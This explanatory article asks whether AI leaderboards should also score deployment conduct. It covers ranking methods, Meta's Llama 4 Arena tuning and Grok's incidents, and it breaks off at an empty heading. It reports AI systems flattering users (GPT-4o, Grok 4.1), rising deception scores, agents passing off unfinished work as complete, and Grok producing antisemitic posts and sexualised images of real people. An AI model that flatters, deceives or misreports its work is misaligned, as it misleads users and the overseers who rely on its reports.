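# Should independent AI leaderboards score deployment conduct alongside capability?

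## What AI leaderboards measure and what deployment conduct means

An AI leaderboard is a public, regularly updated ranking of AI models by score. The best-known leaderboards rank models by capability, meaning how well they perform tasks, as measured by tests or users' votes. They are independent because someone other than the models' makers runs them. Most take little or no account of deployment conduct, which covers how a model behaves once it is in use, the harm it does and how its maker responds. A ranking could in principle count both capability and conduct. Whether it should depends on how well anyone can measure conduct and on how a ranking that ignores conduct affects the laboratories competing in it.

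A company can release a top-ranked model in the same week that its deployed chatbot behaves badly. On 8 July 2025, users of the social network X shared posts in which Grok, xAI's chatbot there, used antisemitic language and praised Adolf Hitler, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Two days later xAI released a new model, Grok 4. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, gave it 73 points on its Intelligence Index, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70 each, according to the announcement reproduced in OODA Loop's *xAI gave us early access to Grok 4*. The posts came before Grok 4, so the score was not for the model that wrote them. But a buyer who looked up Grok 4 that week would have found it in first place, with a score that did not account for the chatbot's recent conduct.

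Such contrasts matter more as reports of harm accumulate. The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI observes that Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena do much to shape how people perceive models, but that the vast majority of their evaluations cover reasoning, coding, mathematics and tasks involving text and images. Developers' own reports do not fill the gap. Of seven prominent models that Stanford HAI compared, only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of nine responsible-AI tests. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index, separate from its capability index, and *Toward a safer future* (2026) cited recent incidents as a reason.

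### How the capability rankings work

Arena users compare two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns many such votes into ratings that rank the models. Each vote records an immediate preference from someone who may not know whether the answer was true and cannot see what the same model did for other users.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. Its fifth version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, has nine components in four categories of equal weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the details:

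| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete 91 tasks and deliver the files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automate 657 workflows in business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Complete 100 tasks from long PDF documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete 66 tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
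| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out 70 scientific tasks in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer 3,000 factual questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for not hallucinating |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

Most of these tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as in chess, because graders compare the models' work in pairs. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model designs with their index scores, converts this rating to the common scale by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. The highest rating at launch, 1,812 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, becomes 0.656, or about 9.8 of the 15 available points.

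Two parts of this index measure conduct. One is the 5% for not hallucinating, which rewards a model for declining to answer when it would otherwise state something false. The other is in AutomationBench-AA, where a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a guardrail, a rule about what it must not do. Neither affects the overall score much. Suppose a model would score 78% on AutomationBench-AA, the best result at launch, but breaks a guardrail in one of every ten tasks that it otherwise completes. Its score on the test drops to about 70%, and its score on the whole index drops by 0.4 of a point. Cutting a hallucination rate from 50% to 40% adds half a point. Claude Opus 5.5 (58) led GPT-6 Astra (57) by one point at the top of the table at launch, so conduct of this sort might decide a near-tie but could hardly do more.

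Epoch AI, a research group, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) without setting weights by hand. A statistical procedure infers from the results themselves how hard each test is and how able each model is. The idea comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* the central formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

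A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the test's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. The units of capability and difficulty are arbitrary; Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The steeper test separates models near its difficulty sharply but distinguishes poorly between models far from it.

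The ECI now draws on 59 tests and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. When a model has several results on one test, for instance from different effort settings, Epoch keeps the highest because it wants the upper end of what the model can do. That rule is sensible for capability but would be backwards for conduct, where evaluators want to know how often a model does its worst. The tests also include Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A better Cybench score counts toward a higher ECI ranking, while Stanford HAI files the same test under responsible AI as a measure of security.

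Adding safety tests to the pool would not make the ECI a measure of conduct either. The procedure allows only positive slopes, which amounts to assuming that more capable models do better on every test. A safety test on which capability made no difference would get a slope near zero and barely change any model's score. A test on which more capable models did worse would not fit the formula. A weighted average avoids this problem because the operator can choose how much conduct counts.

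Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both have ties to the industry they rank. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind Epoch's method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and DeepMind researchers worked on it, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product over which Epoch has full rights. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* discloses that Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has invested in Artificial Analysis.

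### The conduct of a model, a product and a company

"Conduct" covers at least three things that somebody could score: a model's behaviour in safety evaluations, the record of incidents, and the company's practice.

A safety evaluation tests, under set conditions, whether a model behaves harmfully or a tester can get it to do so. For example, the new Safety Index from Artificial Analysis measures how often a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Results like these apply to one version of a model at one setting. On the capability index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum, and there is no reason to assume that behaviour stays the same when capability changes that much.

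Incidents are another matter, because they happen to products in use. After the posts of July 2025 xAI blamed a change to code upstream of the Grok bot, which it called "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains it, an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt, the standing text that a chatbot receives before any user's message, and led the bot to mirror the tone of posts on X, extremist ones included. If that account is right, a business using the same model without the instruction might have seen nothing of the kind, and a mark against the model would land on the wrong thing. (The account also suits xAI, since it protects the model's reputation. Critics whom Stanford HAI cites blamed the company's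 decision to weaken the guardrails.)

Some incidents cannot be attributed to a particular model. When the American fabric retailer Joann went bankrupt, scammers cloned its website to collect shoppers' card details. Stanford HAI lists this as an AI incident because AI tools make such cloning far easier, but a leaderboard could not count it against any one model. Incident counts also mean little without a measure of exposure, such as the number of users, agent runs or miles driven. A new model has no record on the day of its release, when its rank gets the most attention.

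Company practice covers what a firm discloses, how it responds when something goes wrong, and whether it keeps its promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade leading AI companies from A+ to F, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index both score this kind of conduct. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. A company's grade is the same for every model it sells, so OpenAI's grade cannot help a buyer choose among GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

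A leaderboard operator that scores conduct first has to decide whether it is ranking models, products or companies, because one row can't easily cover all three. On the day Grok 4 was released, the model had no incidents on record, but the product, a bot that answers people on X, had had a very bad one two days earlier. The company had to apologize, and others would judge its response. Marking down Grok 4 would have penalized the model for what an earlier version had done, while leaving its row clean would have given the company a fresh start with each release. The operator could choose either option or keep separate tables.

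### Why an unmeasured task loses effort

Leaving conduct out of a ranking may do harm, even if anyone can read about conduct elsewhere. The economic argument for this goes back to Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. It uses the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Supporters of such schemes expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills on the test.

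In the model, the worker adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. The outcome depends on whether the tasks are substitutes, meaning that effort on one raises the cost of effort on the other, or complements, meaning that it lowers that cost.

As an invented example, suppose a laboratory divides its effort between capability, *a*, and conduct, *b*, at a cost of ½*a*² + ½*b*² + ½*ab*. The last term makes the tasks substitutes, since both use the same engineers and computers. The laboratory chooses the effort levels at which *a* + ½*b* equals the reward per unit of effort on capability and *b* + ½*a* equals the reward per unit of effort on conduct. If both rewards are 6, with the one for conduct coming from the law, customers and the staff's own convictions, the laboratory puts 4 units of effort into each task. If a leaderboard then raises only the reward for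 capability, to 9, effort on capability doubles to 8 and effort on conduct halves to 2. The staff care about conduct as much as before, but the capability work they would have to give up for it is now better rewarded.

If the sign of the last term is reversed, so that the tasks are complements, the same rise in the reward increases capability from 12 to 16 and conduct from 12 to 14. The result therefore depends on whether capability and conduct really compete. There is some evidence that they do. Stanford HAI cites studies in which training for one responsible-AI property made others worse, and notes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy. But some good conduct is part of doing the job well. A model that invents facts or breaks its customer's rules does worse work, and the customer will notice. Capability probably competes most with conduct that benefits people other than the buyer, such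 as preventing harm to third parties or publishing an honest account of an incident.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care is not. They prove that if effort moves freely between the two, and a job done without care is worth nothing, the best contract pays a flat fee, because any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the effort to punctuality. More generally, they say an employer can protect a neglected task by rewarding it or by weakening the reward for the task that competes with it for effort. A leaderboard's operator has less control, because the reward for first place comes from customers, investors and the press. The operator can try to measure conduct, but in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the noisier a measure is, the less reward should depend on it.

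Goodhart's law describes a different failure. Discussing monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A teacher who drops creative writing to drill arithmetic may still produce accurate arithmetic scores, whereas under Goodhart's law the scores themselves become unreliable. Holmstrom and Milgrom give an example in a footnote. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

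Capability rankings already have this problem. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular tests, which leads its index to overrate some models. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively. Artificial Analysis has responded by keeping some questions or answers private, and tests with private material now make up 60% of its index. When it introduced the index's fifth version, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Harder tasks, rather than private tests exposing this kind of optimisation, probably account for much of the gap. It was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which Artificial Analysis lists as private.

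Private tests help only with Goodhart's law. Even a capability index that nobody could game would draw effort away from conduct wherever the two compete, perhaps more than a gameable index would, since ranking first would be worth more. A conduct score would encourage laboratories to put effort back into conduct, but they could game it too. A laboratory could raise its model's refusal rate by training it to refuse harmless requests, and could improve its incident record by reporting fewer incidents.

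## Arena and how a capability ranking changes what laboratories do

If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right, laboratories will put effort into whatever a ranking rewards. Arena rewards winning votes, and outsiders have documented in some detail what laboratories do to win them. The site opened in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. It is now a company that sells evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these sales are running at $100 million a year.

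### From votes to ratings

A model's raw win rate depends on which opponents it happened to face. To allow for this, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. It gives each AI model *i* a positive strength π, and the chance that a voter prefers *i* to *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Ratings on a chess-like scale are another way of writing the same strengths. A rating *R* corresponds to a strength of 10^(*R*/400), so only the difference between two ratings matters:

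P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rⱼ* − *Rᵢ*)/400))

A model that is 100 points ahead should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of its battles, excluding ties. With a 17-point lead, it should win only 52%.

The method can also rank models that voters have never compared directly. If voters prefer A to B two times in three, and B to C two times in three, the models' strengths are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so voters should prefer A to C 80% of the time. This inference fails if voters compared A and B mostly on poems, and B and C mostly on code.

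### Choosing the best of 27 variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about two million battles that covered 243 models from 42 providers. The team had a stake in the rankings, since most of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. They began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing, which let a laboratory enter several variants of an unreleased model under code names and publish only the best score. In battles they collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They identified the makers by asking the anonymous models who had built them, so they may have misattributed some. The abstract of the NeurIPS version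 attributes the 27 variants only to "one provider". Arena did not dispute the number in its published reply.

Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good. Their ratings will still differ, because each rests on a limited number of votes, and the highest will on average be about two standard errors too high. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a rating.) Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can join the leaderboard. At that number the standard error is about 11 points against opponents of similar strength, so the luckiest of 27 variants gains about 22 points. The same calculation gives these average gains, in rating points, for other cases:

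| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 3 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 9 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants vary, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is sound and defeats the 100-point claim. The charge that private testing inflates scores still holds, since LMArena's own estimate is above zero.

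LMArena also argued that the inflation disappears as new votes come in. If a variant's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and the variant then collects 9,000 more, the excess shrinks to about 2 points. This correction helps someone who consults the table a month later more than someone who reads the launch announcement.

LMArena's best argument is that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help laboratories find their best model. Suppose the 27 variants differ in their appeal to voters, with a standard deviation of 15 points. After 1,000 votes each, the winner will score on average 37 points above the group's mean, of which about 24 are real and 13 are luck. The 24 points will remain as more votes come in, but they reflect only voters' preference for this variant. A laboratory that chooses among the variants by votes ignores anything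 voters cannot see, which includes most of a model's conduct.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference was noise because the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That was correct, but a laboratory that could keep the higher score and withdraw the lower one would have gained several places from noise alone. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters may well have preferred one version.

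The charges of secrecy and favoritism are weaker. LMArena pointed out that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory using private testing. Arena seems to have offered everyone the same terms, but a laboratory gains much from private testing only if it knows about the option and has many variants to test.

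### Who receives the data

A battle also gives a laboratory a prompt from a real user, which it can study or train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models, whose makers publish more than the weights, 8.9%. By these estimates, the two companies received about as much data as the 124 open models combined. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% and that Singh and colleagues had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The two sides barely disagree on the open models' share, since the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%.

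One reason is that Arena did not show every model equally often. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a small company, ever exceeded 3.3%. LMArena did not deny this, and said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, whoever made them. That policy is reasonable for a chat site, but it also gives the most data to the laboratories that already lead.

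To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, drawing 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. The last figure is 112% higher than the first, and this relative gain made headlines. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The extra data had taught the model to do well on Arena's kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable.

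LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena data, for the reason Goodhart gave. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, but nobody knows how many rating points it would add with human voters. Some gain is likely, because prompts recur. Cohere's models received 7.3% of their December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January.

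The criticism about retired models held up best. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings of the models that remain. In one simulation of 2,000 battles among four models, the mix of tasks gradually changed, and retiring one model halfway through changed the whole ranking. LMArena promised to mark retired models, and it now keeps a public list of them.

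### The Llama 4 ranking

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in early April 2025. In its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*, Meta advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That score put it second, as The Verge reported in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The downloadable version was a different model. After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed that its answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The drop in rank exaggerates the difference in score, because neighbouring models' scores were often very close.

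Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, told the *Financial Times* as he was leaving the company that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

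Meta tuned a model to please Arena voters, advertised its score, and released a different version. This is the clearest case on record of Arena's ranking changing what a laboratory builds. A laboratory could do the same with a conduct score if it were allowed to submit a specially cautious version for testing.

Arena has tightened its rules since then. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 it began filtering out votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also began labeling a model "preliminary" if its maker had tested it anonymously before release, and the label stays until enough new votes have come in. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a laboratory that wanted to launch a model on Arena before its public release had to confirm in writing that the Arena version and the public version were identical.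 If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The April policy still let a developer choose the system prompt for a public model's test, but the current policy no longer mentions that option.

These rules deal with the Llama 4 problem better than with private testing. Laboratories may still test several variants, and Arena still gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, but it has done neither. With 1,000 votes per variant, choosing the best of three would add about 9 points to the score by luck, instead of 22. A reader who sees the preliminary label cannot tell whether the model outscored one other variant or thirty.

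### What a high rank is worth

Laboratories behave as though rank matters. Meta put its Arena score in the launch announcement. In November 2024 Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google regained it with another model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that a company is unlikely to produce two leading models in a week unless it is testing several at once, which is a plausible inference. Laboratories also pay Arena for evaluations, and other organisations rely on its rankings. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, uses Arena ranks in choosing which companies to grade.

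It is much less certain whether a high rank wins customers, contracts or investment. Singh and colleagues say that Arena strongly influences the press, industry and academia, but they did not measure sales. Some evidence suggests that many buyers chose models in other ways. The Decoder observed in April 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were widely used, ranked below Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model. It also reported that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had found Claude 3.5 among the strongest models for everyday work, although it ranked much lower on Arena.

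The commercial effect of a model's Arena rank is hard to isolate because a model usually gets its rank at about the time it goes on sale, when its price, publicity and abilities also affect demand. Changes in Arena's method offer the best opportunities to study the effect, because they alter ranks without altering the models. A researcher could check whether developers used a model less after such a change lowered its rank. Until someone does this, the commercial value of a place on Arena is only a reasonable assumption.

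According to LeCun, the Llama 4 affair led Mark Zuckerberg to lose confidence in everyone involved and sideline Meta's whole generative AI organisation. LeCun was leaving for his own company and had little reason to soften his account. If it is accurate, the damage came from the misleading results rather than a low rank, which suggests that exposure can also hurt a laboratory's staff, at least when it embarrasses the chief executive.

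According to Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, laboratories will work to raise their rank if they believe a high rank brings rewards, whether or not customers care about it. Arena's record supports this well. The argument's second part is that this effort comes at the expense of something else, and the Arena cases contain no evidence on that. Nobody has compared how much work Meta put into safety before and after it began testing its 27 variants.

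### Whether voters reward flattery

Arena's votes might affect conduct more directly, by rewarding models for telling people what they want to hear. Voters respond to things other than substance. Arena can add terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences between the two answers in features such as length and formatting, estimate how much these features help an answer win, and remove their effect from the ratings. With this adjustment, which Arena calls style control, the experimental Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth.

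In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. It found that these votes were biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It corrected for both biases in the same way as for style.

Flattery is harder to remove, because a short, plain answer can flatter too. A commenter in the newsletter thezvi joked that the way to win on Arena was to start by praising the user, as the experimental Llama 4 often did. Research gives this worry some support. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing data on human preferences and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched their own views. People also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct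 one. The study did not use Arena's leaderboard, so it doesn't measure how many rating points flattery adds there, but it makes some gain likely.

The best-known case of flattery in a deployed model, which did not involve Arena, began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users too readily, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Training rewards a model for good answers, and OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

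Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided whether a model could launch specifically measured sycophancy, so OpenAI went ahead. Afterwards it said that it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

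An Arena vote is a similar signal because it records one person's immediate approval of one answer. The GPT-4o case therefore makes it more plausible that training for Arena votes could produce a sycophantic model, though OpenAI did not blame the leaderboard. The case also suggests measuring sycophancy alongside approval, since OpenAI measured approval but not sycophancy and relied on the approval data when the two conflicted.

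Arena has begun to rely less on votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. Arena assigns models at random to tasks that users bring. Two of the first five measures tracked user approval, through clicks on an approve button and the balance of praise and complaints. A third tracked whether users accepted the agent's corrections. The other two, which an agent cannot improve by flattering users, used computer records of how long it took to recover from a failed command and how often it called a tool that did not exist.

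Arena had to fix two of these measures within months. The measure of corrections covered only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. The measure of failed commands had a similar flaw, giving no credit to a model whose commands never failed. Arena now counts the mistakes themselves in both. A conduct score that graded companies only on how well they handled incidents would repeat the error, since a company without incidents would have nothing to be graded on.

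User approval also misses what Arena calls bluffing, in which an agent presents an unfinished job as complete, because a user who does not notice may well click approve. On 8 October 2026 Arena launched another leaderboard, the Alignment Index, which uses records of real agent sessions to measure this kind of deceptive completion, along with unauthorized actions and false attribution.

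## Grok, a highly ranked model with a record of harm

Since July 2025, xAI has repeatedly placed models near the top of capability leaderboards, and its chatbot, Grok, has caused two notorious incidents. The company's history shows what happens to a model's rank when the product built on it does harm.

### The antisemitic posts and Grok 4

xAI apologised on the night of 11 July 2025, three days after the antisemitic posts, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. By the company's account, the faulty code that it blamed was live for 16 hours. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to something more deliberate. Over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

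Elon Musk, who owns xAI, offered a third explanation. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. His explanation is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that the fault was independent of the language model.

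On launch day, users found that when they asked Grok 4 for its opinion of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's statements and answered in line with them. Later, when users asked only for its surname, it consistently replied "Hitler", according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Neither behavior counted against Grok 4 on the Artificial Analysis index, where it ranked first.

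### First place on Arena

Grok 4 did much worse with Arena's voters, ranking 33rd according to *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI's announcement of its successor. xAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to improve the new model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. Over two weeks of blind comparisons on live traffic, Grok 4.1 beat the old model 64.78% of the time. On 17 November 2025, xAI announced that Grok 4.1 was first on Arena's text leaderboard with 1,483 points, 31 ahead of the best rival, a lead it called "commanding". By Arena's formula, a model with a 31-point lead over another wins about 54% of their battles.

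Eight days later the model ranked second. Its rating had barely changed, to 1,481, so a rival must have overtaken it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grok's 1481 ELO 'Not Bad For Now'* reported Musk's prediction that Grok would be first by January.

xAI also published a model card, a document that describes a model's test results and limits. It reported better blocking of harmful uses but worse honesty, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. The sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the thinking version of Grok 4.1, and the deception rate on a test called MASK rose from 0.43 to 0.49.

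xAI's entry climbed from 33rd to first while its sycophancy score nearly tripled. One would expect this if Arena's voters reward flattery, and the case bears on Arena more directly than GPT-4o's did. But it is only one model, and xAI changed many things at once. Settling the matter would require checking whether the sycophantic answers were the ones that won votes. The card shows that xAI had measured the increase in sycophancy by the time it launched the model.

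### The sexualised images of January 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok's account to alter photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. The bot posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation, that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

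Three groups estimated how many images were sexualised. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher whose figures appear in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), analysed one day of the account's posts. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Conger and colleagues published a total of 1.8 million and the CCDH a total of 3 million, which the table converts to hourly averages.

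| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 11,400 |

The counts differ partly because of definitions. CCDH, for example, counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. But even the lowest count is about 85 times the average of 79 an hour that Oh found on the five other leading sites for such images. X's size cannot fully explain the result either, since sexualised images made up at least 41% of Grok's posts by the newspaper's estimate and 65% by CCDH's.

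The estimate for children rests on 101 images, about 0.5% of CCDH's sample. Applied to 4.6 million images, that share gives roughly 23,000. Sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and classifier errors could widen it. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but that figure includes images that were not sexualised.

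CCDH did not look at users' prompts, so it could not tell altered photographs of real people from images Grok had invented. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, in a summary labelled "AI generated". A leaderboard that based its conduct scores on such a record would repeat the mistake. If it counted entries, it would also give these millions of images the same weight as one bad answer.

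### What xAI changed and what still worked

At the start of January, X's Safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which put the responsibility on users. xAI itself stayed silent for days. *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (Ars Technica, 2026) pointed out that an apology Grok posted was only text a user had asked it to write. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted another post on the Grok account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes.

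X imposed the first real restriction on 8 January, when it limited the account's image creation to paying users. That greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still digitally undress people. On 14 January, X stopped everyone from using the account to put real people in bikinis and similar clothing.

Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, the bot ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The Internet Watch Foundation found that people had also used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

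X was also slow to remove images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, and even after a post disappeared, its image stayed available through a direct link. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on Grok's platform. The June report is better evidence of a failure to remove old images than of a failure to block new ones.

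### How xAI ranked afterwards

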